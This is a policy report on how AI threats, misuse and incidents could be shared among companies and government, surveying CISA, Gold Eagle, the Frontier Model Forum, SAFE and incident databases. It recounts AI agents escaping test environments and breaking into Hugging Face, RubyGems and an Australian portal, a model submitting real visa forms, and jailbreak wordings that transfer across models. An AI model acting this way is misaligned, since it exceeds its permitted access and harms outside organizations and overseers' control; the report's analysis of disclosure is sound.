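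Counts of reported attacks are no better, because members have a place to send reports and non-members may not. A better measure would be something common that outsiders can observe equally well for members and non-members, such as how many days an office leaves a known flaw unfixed on a public server. CISA's scans already collect much of this data for the offices that accept them.

A drill could measure how many of CIS's member offices act on the warnings they receive. CIS could send a harmless test address to a randomly chosen half of its members one week and to the other half the next, and count how many offices had blocked it by the following day. Offices that had not yet received the warning would show how much blocking happens without it. The drill could not show whether blocking an address would have stopped a capable intruder.

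## What exists today for sharing AI threats?

No organization does for AI companies what the election center did for county clerks. A company that learns something worrying about its own model, or about a person misusing it, can choose among several voluntary channels, but each covers only part of the problem and some have not opened yet. The most developed is Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, and it does not handle reports about the models themselves. (State laws also compel the largest developers to report some incidents.)

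AI companies can be slow to disclose that a model has misbehaved. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer on its own, broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), independent researchers had found out about some of them first.

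### CISA's AI playbook

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office. The agency wrote it for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it plans cyber defense with companies and other governments. Partners can report security incidents or vulnerabilities involving AI systems to CISA, and the playbook sets out which protections cover a report and what the agency does with it. CISA asked partners to add these steps to their existing procedures, so the playbook required no new organization.

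It covers security, so a hospital would probably have nothing to report to CISA if its AI scheduling system ranked patients wrongly because of bad design rather than an attack.

The playbook also depends on CISA having staff ready to respond to companies. An anonymous industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said that staff cuts and doubts about the agency's future had made it harder for companies to know with whom to share threat intelligence. The remaining employees, the source said, did not seem as free to work with industry as before. This is one person's view, but it fits the Arizona secretary of state's 2025 complaint of "radio silence". Cybersecurity Dive reported that in February 2026 CISA was still developing a replacement for the 2006 framework under which federal officials and infrastructure companies had met.

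### The AI center that has not opened

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to create an information-sharing center for AI, the AI-ISAC. It would be the first such center for a technology rather than a sector, and its warnings would go to every kind of critical infrastructure.

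AI companies would probably be the main source of reports. They would tell each other and the government about threats, and federal agencies would then alert businesses. Cybersecurity Dive lists autonomous malware, sophisticated phishing and vulnerabilities in AI models as likely subjects. Those would cover two of the three kinds of AI report, misuse and model vulnerabilities. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* also mentions AI-related incident reports, though in the context of cybersecurity.

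The center apparently still did not exist in early December 2026. In February, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director, described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options that was moving through the government. He knew of no launch date. Officials were still deciding how to divide leadership between government and industry, much as election officials and DHS had in 2017, and they did not want to duplicate what private groups already offered.

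Andersen also hoped to get the center right so that companies would not later feel they needed to build "a separate, parallel group." Six months after that remark, an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations proposed such a group.

### Who runs Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, by contrast, began because AI models had become so good at finding software bugs that maintainers could not keep up. Many open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, depend on volunteers, who complained of a flood of AI-generated bug reports, some of them surprisingly accurate.

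On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The secretary had to consult the national cyber director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, according to the clause quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, about two weeks late.

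The Trump administration's Gold Eagle clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities is based in the Treasury, with support from other departments, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The administration did not say at first who would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). By September, the law firm Wiley Rein was listing the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the former Defense Department) as joint managers in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), but it is still unclear who decides when they disagree.

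Most of the participants have not been publicly named. The White House (2026) mentioned "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies without naming any. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic has said it would take part. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the group included developers of open-source AI models but did not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

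### From a bug report to a patch

The order and CISA's later guidance describe a sequence that runs roughly like this:

1. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning, so that two teams do not search the same program while nobody looks at another.
2. Somebody reports a flaw. Anyone may do so, by name or anonymously, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.
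3. Software takes in the reports, checks whether the flaws are real and merges duplicates.
4. A report that meets the rules for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE, an older online platform. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to write a fix before publishing.
5. The maintainers write the fix, and the clearinghouse helps them decide which flaws to deal with first.
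6. Software vendors, infrastructure operators and federal agencies receive the information and the patch.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and analysts at its CERT Coordination Center handle the cases. Official accounts of how VINCE and Gold Eagle fit together have changed. In July the administration presented VINCE as the place where anyone could report to Gold Eagle. In August CISA described Gold Eagle as an extra tool that screens AI-enabled reports before they reach VINCE, and told people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly. On that description, much of what is new about Gold Eagle is a large filter in front of VINCE. CISA also said Gold Eagle would supplement private efforts rather than replace them, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

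Like an information-sharing center, Gold Eagle coordinates but cannot make anyone fix a flaw, and it does not penalize maintainers who ignore reports.

### What experts think of Gold Eagle

The most common objection is that the bottleneck is fixing flaws rather than finding them, a view reported in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026). An opinion piece in CyberScoop, published before Gold Eagle's launch, warned of a body that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee" and stalls when the difficult work begins. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit.

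This is an argument about where Gold Eagle should spend its effort, and some of its critics agree it could help there. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government." Unlike a volunteer maintaining a code library, the government knows which industries foreign hackers are after.

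Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security, doubted that the CERT Coordination Center could afford enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute says automation and AI will analyze and rank the reports before they reach the analysts. That would speed up the sorting, but a person may still have to find a maintainer and persuade them to act.

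Gold Eagle will also see only a small share of all flaws, because most people who find one will still tell the vendor or maintainer first. Coordinated scanning has the same limit, because researchers around the world can scan whatever they like. Moussouris thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

The flaws VINCE does collect make it a tempting target. A hacker who broke in could find unpatched vulnerabilities in hundreds of programs, and Moussouris called such a store a "bug jackpot". The election center also held sensitive reports, but a list of hostile addresses is much less useful to a hacker than a list of unpatched vulnerabilities.

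Several experts objected to the Treasury's role. Moussouris said researchers had decades of trust in the CERT Coordination Center and working relationships with CISA, but neither with the Treasury. One reason for choosing the Treasury is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. CISA has also said it is helping to run the clearinghouse. But if trust matters as much here as it did with election officials, the Treasury will have to earn it from researchers it barely knows.

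Alex Stamos, the chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle. Companies had already built similar programs: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. Stamos said that if the government wanted a role, it should rebuild CISA, which Congress had chosen for the job. CISA had itself made the same complaint about the election center, calling it redundant. Lorenc was less concerned about the overlap and expected the various programs to agree on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order."

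The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), published a month before Gold Eagle launched, opposed any state-run clearinghouse. It warned of national security groupthink, of companies capturing their regulators, and of officials seeing proprietary algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It preferred decentralized disclosure and cited Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave outside organizations direct access to Mythos to look for flaws. The worry about weights seems premature, because Gold Eagle collects bug reports and nobody has to join. Participants could still leave, though, if they suspected that officials wanted more than bug reports.

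Legal risk gives companies a more immediate reason to hesitate. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a lawyer's warning that reporting a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that reported flaws. The administration relies on the 2015 sharing law for that protection and has asked Congress to renew it for ten years.

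Moussouris also asked the government to record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped." It is similarly hard to tell whether the election center prevented break-ins.

### Software flaws, not misbehaving models

The "AI" in Gold Eagle's mandate refers to the tool that finds flaws. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into a company through a flaw in a web server's code. Gold Eagle could take a report about the flaw, but it has no process for handling a report that a model attacked someone without instructions to do so.

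Wiley Rein's alert distinguishes reporting a flaw through Gold Eagle from reporting an attack in progress, which should still go through the existing incident channels.

A phrasing that gets a chatbot to give forbidden instructions does not fit Gold Eagle either. Gold Eagle's process ends with a patch that operators can install, and a weak safeguard in a model can rarely be fixed that way. A bug in the ordinary code around a model, such as a chatbot website's login page, would presumably qualify.

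The June order addresses what AI models can do in a section separate from the clearinghouse. According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), that section directs officials to measure models' hacking abilities, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and design a voluntary framework for working with their developers.

### The encryption disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery that fit none of these channels well. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They told the US government before announcing it publicly, named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat.

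Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to newer encryption standards, which the findings do not affect. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The government therefore had time to warn some of those most at risk before the public heard, as an information-sharing center is supposed to do.

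But this was a one-off disclosure by two companies with senior contacts in Washington, and a small developer might not have known whom to call. The disclosure also differed from an ordinary bug report, because no single maintainer can patch a mathematical method that thousands of products use. Everyone who relies on the method has to switch to another, which can take years. The weakness was in the encryption and the models had behaved as their developers wanted, so it was not a model vulnerability either.

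### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The companies that train the most capable models have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI.

Members both send and receive reports. They can report flaws in models and safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Each company then decides how to act on what it learns. This arrangement suits model vulnerabilities well because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's, and the reports reach the people who can fix the models.

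The forum has published little about individual exchanges, so outsiders can't tell how much its members share. It also has very few members. MS-ISAC's warnings could reach a town's water department, but a hospital or school that uses a chatbot isn't represented in the forum and may never learn of a problem the members have discussed.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the parallel group that Andersen hoped to avoid. The Open Secure AI Alliance, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced the plan on August 4, 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which organizations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. SAFE would notify any affected organizations, and participants would then study together what went wrong.

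Their review would cover the whole system around the model, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring, operators and suppliers. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and advice. The draft calls for independent governance, with no single vendor controlling the findings, and for equal treatment of open and proprietary systems. It emphasizes learning over blame or enforcement.

SAFE is the closest of these channels to an election center for AI, and the only one designed mainly around failures of AI systems in use. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs explained why channels for software flaws don't fit these failures. When a model finds and uses access it should not have had, Krell said, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish." An agent may also behave differently the next time, so there may be no signature for other companies to look for.

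Krell expected the most valuable reports to be about near misses, such as an agent testing a boundary and failing to get through. Nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about them. These reports are also the easiest to withhold, because there is no victim to complain.

SAFE is still a proposal. Its backers have asked the public for ideas on how it should work, and the draft principles don't settle who would pay for it or how quickly a warning would go out. A careful joint review might take months, but a company running a similar agent would want to hear something the same day.

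### Public incident databases

A nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a case. Editors review submissions and make the ones they accept public. Most entries draw on news coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar monitor that gathers news reports automatically.

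These databases accept a wider range of harms than the security channels do, including wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition matches and scams that used cloned voices. But most cases reach the databases only when they reach the press, which is late for a warning. The databases also contain almost none of the near misses that interest Krell.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing project, started in 2024, resembles an information-sharing center. Organizations can submit reports of AI security incidents, and approved participants receive versions that do not identify the source. The election center protected counties' names in a similar way.

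### The CIS pilot with OpenAI

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that ran the election center, is also working on AI, though not on incident reports. On September 3, 2026, it announced a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC (CIS, 2026). State and local governments and infrastructure organizations of different sizes will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their own systems, check which ones are real and decide what to fix first. CIS will turn the results into guidance for others.

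The pilot is currently a project to help defenders use AI, and the participants' findings are about their own networks. CIS's announcement doesn't mention a way for a county to report that a chatbot had given voters the wrong election date, or for OpenAI to warn counties about a group misusing its models. Such a channel could develop from the pilot, since it puts an AI company in regular contact with MS-ISAC's members.

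### What the White House task force has said

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department during testing in May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

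The episode prompted the first action of Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The force, led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear whether the force has the legal power to enforce these demands.

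In mid-October the White House AI task force held its first formal meeting and adopted a charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It put Emil Michael, the Department of War's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

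On November 12 Michael told the force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, Reuters reported. Members also discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. It isn't clear from public accounts of these meetings what counts as an incident, which office would receive a report or whether other companies would see it. If they wouldn't, only the government would be warned.

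CISA's name is on the voluntary practices, but the agency has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts worry the task force could stumble without CISA when working with infrastructure operators. CISA learned over several years, after a bad start, how to get wary local officials to report problems. That spring, it had already taken what Axios called a "backseat role" in the government's response to the hacking threat from Mythos and similar models.

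### Which reports each channel accepts

For channels that have not opened, the entries are guesses based on what their planners have said.

| Channel | AI incidents | Misuse reports | Model vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | Security incidents only | Possibly, if the misuse is a cyberattack | Yes |
| AI information-sharing center (planned) | Probably, if related to security | Probably | Probably |
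| Gold Eagle | No | No | No, only flaws in ordinary software |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Only if they reveal a flaw, threat or dangerous capability | Some, as threats | Yes |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | Security incidents and near misses | Unclear | Probably, if an incident reveals one |
| Public incident databases | Yes | Yes, if someone was harmed | Rarely |
| CIS pilot with OpenAI | No | No | No |
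| Task force's reporting process (in design) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

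## Which AI problems could such a center handle?

A center like the one for elections could help with flaws in AI models and with organized misuse. It would help less with AI incidents, because the company that knows most about an incident is often the one whose model caused it.

The election center's work had five steps: detection, reporting, analysis, warning and action. Reports of model vulnerabilities get as far as the warning, but most people who would receive it can't repair a model. Misuse reports stall at analysis because a criminal and an innocent customer can look alike. AI incidents can stall earlier, at detection or reporting, because developers have missed what their own models did, or have noticed and told nobody outside for weeks.

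### One flaw, several models

A phrasing that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often gets past another's. Developers train their models on much of the same text and teach them to refuse requests in similar ways, so the models tend to share weaknesses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these "universal flaws".

Anyone who finds such a flaw has to tell each developer separately. Longpre's team compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic, and people often post working tricks on social media instead.

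Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, although the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to do so.

A center could help most here by taking a single report, trying its phrasing on every member's model, and telling the developers whose models failed. A developer would find that hard to do alone, because it would have to attack its competitors' products. The election center did a simpler version of this for flaws that researchers found in election offices' systems.

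FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre's team built, already delivers reports to the developers, databases and agencies that the reporter chooses. A reporter has to answer as few as six questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. The system has no analysts of its own, and its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Why a repair can be partial

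A programmer who fixes a web server can usually find the faulty lines of code and replace them. An AI developer has no such lines to replace, because the model learned to refuse harmful requests during training and that tendency is spread across billions of numbers. The developer can train the model to resist the reported phrasing, but a reworded version may still work.

Software patches have problems too. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that testing and installing them can take weeks or months. But once a server has the right patch, the flaw it fixes is gone, and the center can tell members the matter is closed, which it could rarely do for a problem with a model.

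The developer can also put a filter in front of the model, but the filter will block some legitimate users. In July 2026, while investigating an attack on its own systems, Hugging Face submitted records of the attack to commercial AI models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then did the analysis with an open model on its own computers. A developer that tightened its filters after every warning would block more legitimate investigators.

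Developers also need precise reports. Anthropic offers Claude in several models, versions and modes, through its own website and inside other companies' products. A flaw may appear in some of these but not others, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. A center's staff could ask the reporter for the missing details, much as the election center's analysts did when a county sent in a strange email.

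### Warnings that teach the attack

The exact wording that defeats a chatbot's safeguards is riskier to share than a hostile internet address, because anyone who reads the wording can type it in, whereas the address is of little use to a criminal. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can wait to publish it until users have had time to install a patch. If a flaw in a model is only partly fixed, there may never be a safe time to publish it.

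The center could mark the exact wording RED under the Traffic Light Protocol and share it only with staff at the affected developers. That might be a few dozen people, compared with the thousands of election officials who received the election center's alerts. A collection of working tricks would still attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports centrally, but a center that wanted to compare new flaws with earlier ones would need to keep some record.

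Keeping a trick secret is also pointless if it is already on social media. The people who receive reports told Longpre's team that they need to know whether it is, so they can decide what to fix first. Only two of the forms included that question, Google's and the one from the CERT Coordination Center, which also handles Gold Eagle's cases.

Other members would get a vaguer warning, and many could do little with it. A school that learned its chatbot had a weak safeguard could switch the chatbot off or supervise its use until the developer responded.

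A business that runs a downloaded model has more options. In their letter, the senators describe a test in which, according to researchers at the AI company Cohere, a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorization. The senators say the finding does not establish malicious intent. Whatever the reason, a hospital using that model could block the server's address, just as a county could after an alert from the election center. The hospital would not need to wait for the Chinese developer, which would probably not belong to an American center.

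A center would have to turn some reports away. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Few of the 12 systems warned reporters about this. FLARE-AI asks about such material in its first step and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

Model vulnerabilities are well suited to a small, closed exchange among developers, with a few analysts to test each flaw. A mass-membership center suits them only when the people running a model can protect themselves.

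### What companies could tell each other about misuse

Suppose an AI company discovers that a fraud ring has been using its chatbot to write fake bank emails, and closes the ring's account. The ring can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. It may already have been using one company's model to write the emails and another's to clone a banker's voice, in which case each company would see only part of the fraud.

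Account details are the easiest to share. A competitor can search for an email address, phone number or internet address in seconds, but the ring can replace all of them almost as fast. Payment details stay useful longer because a new card is harder to get than a new email address, and ten accounts with different names may all use the same card.

Patterns of use are the hardest for the ring to change. It may always ask for the same kind of email, for customers of the same four banks, in the same order. These patterns are also the hardest to match reliably, because a bank's own security trainers might make very similar requests. A warning about a pattern is therefore better used to prompt another company to look more closely at an account than to close it automatically.

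Everyone in this chain can act on the warning, unlike most recipients of a warning about a model flaw. The other AI companies can look for the ring, and the banks can warn customers and block the emails.

### Privacy and innocent users

The election center mostly shared facts about machines, while a misuse report is about a person, and its evidence may include conversations about that person's health, marriage or debts. A competitor looking for the fraud ring needs the payment details and perhaps a sample email, but not the rest of the conversations.

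Companies could reduce the exposure by comparing scrambled versions of phone or card numbers, so that each learns only which ones match. This gives customers limited protection, because there are few enough possible phone numbers that someone with an ordinary scrambled list could scramble them all and see which ones appear on it.

The 2015 information-sharing law gives companies some legal protection. Reuters reported in November that industry values it because it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break rules on wiretapping or surveillance. But the law was due to expire in December 2026, and it deals with cybersecurity. Fake bank emails that steal passwords would plausibly count as a cyber threat, but a romance scammer's messages probably would not, even if a chatbot wrote all of them.

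Wrongly flagging people is a bigger problem here than it was for election offices. Suppose a company has a million users, of whom 100 are criminals, and its software flags 90 of the criminals and one in every thousand innocent users. The company would flag about 1,000 innocent people, so roughly 11 of every 12 names it passed on would belong to innocent people.

Analysts could remove many of those names by reviewing the cases, as CIS's staff did with Albert alerts before calling a county. But reviewing a misuse case requires reading a customer's conversations, and the reviewer may still be unable to settle the case. According to the senators' letter, major banks have found AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes can't tell whether the customer or a criminal sent them.

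A wrong entry on a shared list would also do more harm than a wrong decision by one company. If the first provider that blocked Hugging Face's requests had reported the company to every other developer as a suspected attacker, Hugging Face could have lost access to all of their models during a real attack. A county that wrongly blocks an internet address loses access to a website for a while and can easily undo the block, but a person wrongly placed on a list shared by several companies might never learn why the companies closed their accounts.

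### Deepfakes and influence campaigns

Some deepfakes are plainly evidence of fraud. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to steal someone's savings, a center could handle the case much like a fake bank email, regardless of the technology.

Handling political AI problems would revive the dispute that damaged the election center. Suppose that a month before an election, a state official reports a convincing fake recording in which a candidate admits to taking bribes. The center asks AI companies to find out whose account produced it. The account could belong to a foreign intelligence service, a rival campaign or a comedian, and the First Amendment protects much of what a campaign or comedian might say. If the center had federal money and a company closed the account after the center's request, critics would see this as switchboarding.

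Critics might object even more strongly than before. In 2020, social media companies decided what to do with posts that people had already written, but an AI company that closes an account stops the person from using its tool to write new ones.

Reporting only behavior, such as a foreign government secretly running hundreds of accounts, would be easier to defend and might keep the center out of the argument. But analysts often can't tell who is behind a campaign until they have investigated it, and if 2020 is a guide, many reports would turn out to be about citizens criticizing their own government.

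A fake election-office message giving the wrong voting date is the strongest case for sharing, but even that might not be worth the risk to the center's other work. The 2025 cuts hit the election center's hacking alerts as well. A center that excluded all political content would miss some real foreign campaigns, but it would protect the exchange of reports about hackers and fraud rings.

Misuse reports are worth sharing when they concern an organized group, a person has reviewed the evidence, and the harm is hacking or fraud. A shared list of individual users who merely look suspicious would probably do more harm than good.

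### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

The timeline below shows who knew what before and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It comes mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face for weaknesses | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet against the rules | One team at OpenAI |
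| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
| July 5 | OpenAI investigates an outage and finds that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 6 | OpenAI reports a flaw in that service's software to its maker, JFrog | JFrog, but only about the flaw |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI |
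| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, by July 16 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement | The public, but not whose model it was |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | Neither company knows of the connection |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives another alert and investigates | OpenAI's security staff |
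| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two cases and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

The May 13 probing only became widely known in September, after Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found more evidence of it. OpenAI said it had disclosed the event in its August report, but researchers told Reuters the activity seemed to go further than the report described, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Wiedermann-Moeller thinks noticing the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing and the attack were part of the same operation, so noticing it could have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had tightened its controls in response.

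JFrog heard about its flaw a day after OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service. A developer that finds a bug in someone else's product knows whom to tell. OpenAI has a written policy for such reports, which in some circumstances allows it to tell CISA or an emergency response team without the vendor's consent. But OpenAI had no equally clear way to report that its own agents were escaping. In September it said it wanted to create a standard for disclosing such incidents, according to Gizmodo.

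### What a center would have changed

In May and June, a center would probably have changed very little, because it cannot pass on news that has not reached the right people inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the team that noticed an agent on the internet in late May did not convey the significance of this to the leaders who handled the July 5 response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

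If OpenAI had understood what it was seeing in May and reported a near miss, the report would have been most useful to other developers. The response to OpenAI's public announcement in July suggests what effect an earlier report might have had. Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after the announcement, and by the next day had identified three cases in which its models broke into real organizations' systems, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest case dated from April. PBS reported that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the break-ins had gone undetected until the review.

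Anthropic published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other AI labs to conduct similar reviews. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. One company's disclosure therefore served as a warning to another without any center, but a confidential warning in late May might have started Anthropic's search nearly two months earlier.

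A center could also have helped in mid-July, when Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and OpenAI had records of the attacker. The companies were in touch on July 17, but OpenAI asked only about its own data. On July 20 they found that both were investigating the same stolen credentials, and that Hugging Face had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

Suppose Hugging Face had sent these details to a center on July 16 and every major developer had searched its records for them, much as the states did in 2016 with the addresses from the attack on Illinois. OpenAI might have made the connection up to four days sooner, although it is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, so the search would mainly have helped OpenAI. Its agents were still breaking further into the company's own systems and gained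 administrator access to one of them on July 19.

### Other incidents that came out late

The delays in other cases had different causes, and a center would have helped with only some of them.

| Affected organization | Developer | First known activity | Developer identified it | Developer told the organization | Developer's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed organizations | Anthropic | April | By July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
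| RubyGems | OpenAI | May | September | Not before September | September |
| Australia's Medicare data portal | OpenAI | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 | September 23 |

RubyGems, which distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language, announced a major attack on May 12 and suspended new account registrations (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). Four months later, outside researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence: OpenAI had been unable to find the attack in its own records, or it had found the attack and chosen not to tell RubyGems. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees made the connection only after the researchers did, which supports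 the first explanation.

A center might have made the biggest difference in this case. The attackers had left clues pointing to OpenAI in their files. An analyst who received the files from RubyGems in May could have asked each developer whether its agents were involved, and OpenAI might have found its problem before July. But RubyGems would have had to know about the center and send it the files, and the analyst would have had to suspect an AI company of causing an attack when hardly anyone did.

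The Australian case was partly a failure of communication. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), an agent got into the Medicare portal on June 18 while researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI learned of the suspected breach in mid-August but waited almost four weeks to tell the government, because it wanted to investigate and give a full account first. It then relied on an email to a generic government inbox, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The public found out from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

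A center could have fixed the inbox problem by keeping a list of whom to call, which is how DHS dealt with its main failure of 2016. It could also have encouraged an early, incomplete report, since the election center's members often wrote in before they understood what they were seeing. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

But a center would not have changed who decides what counts as an incident. Agents also visited the website of another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare, and OpenAI judged that this did not meet its own criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access." That judgment may well be right, but OpenAI alone made it. Members of a voluntary center make the same kind of judgment whenever they choose whether to report.

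Agents from OpenAI also affected a dormant German wiki. According to Gizmodo, two anonymous sources told Reuters that the company had known about this for weeks before the story came out. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. If the sources are right, a voluntary center would not have helped, because the company kept the information to itself, which is the situation legal reporting deadlines are meant for.

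### Counties and developers

Election offices were good candidates for a shared warning network because there were thousands of them, they did similar work, and outsiders were attacking them. A county reporting an attack had to admit, at worst, that someone had broken in. By contrast, only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and a developer whose model breaks into a website has to report what its own product did. It may then face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. After OpenAI's disclosure, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company.

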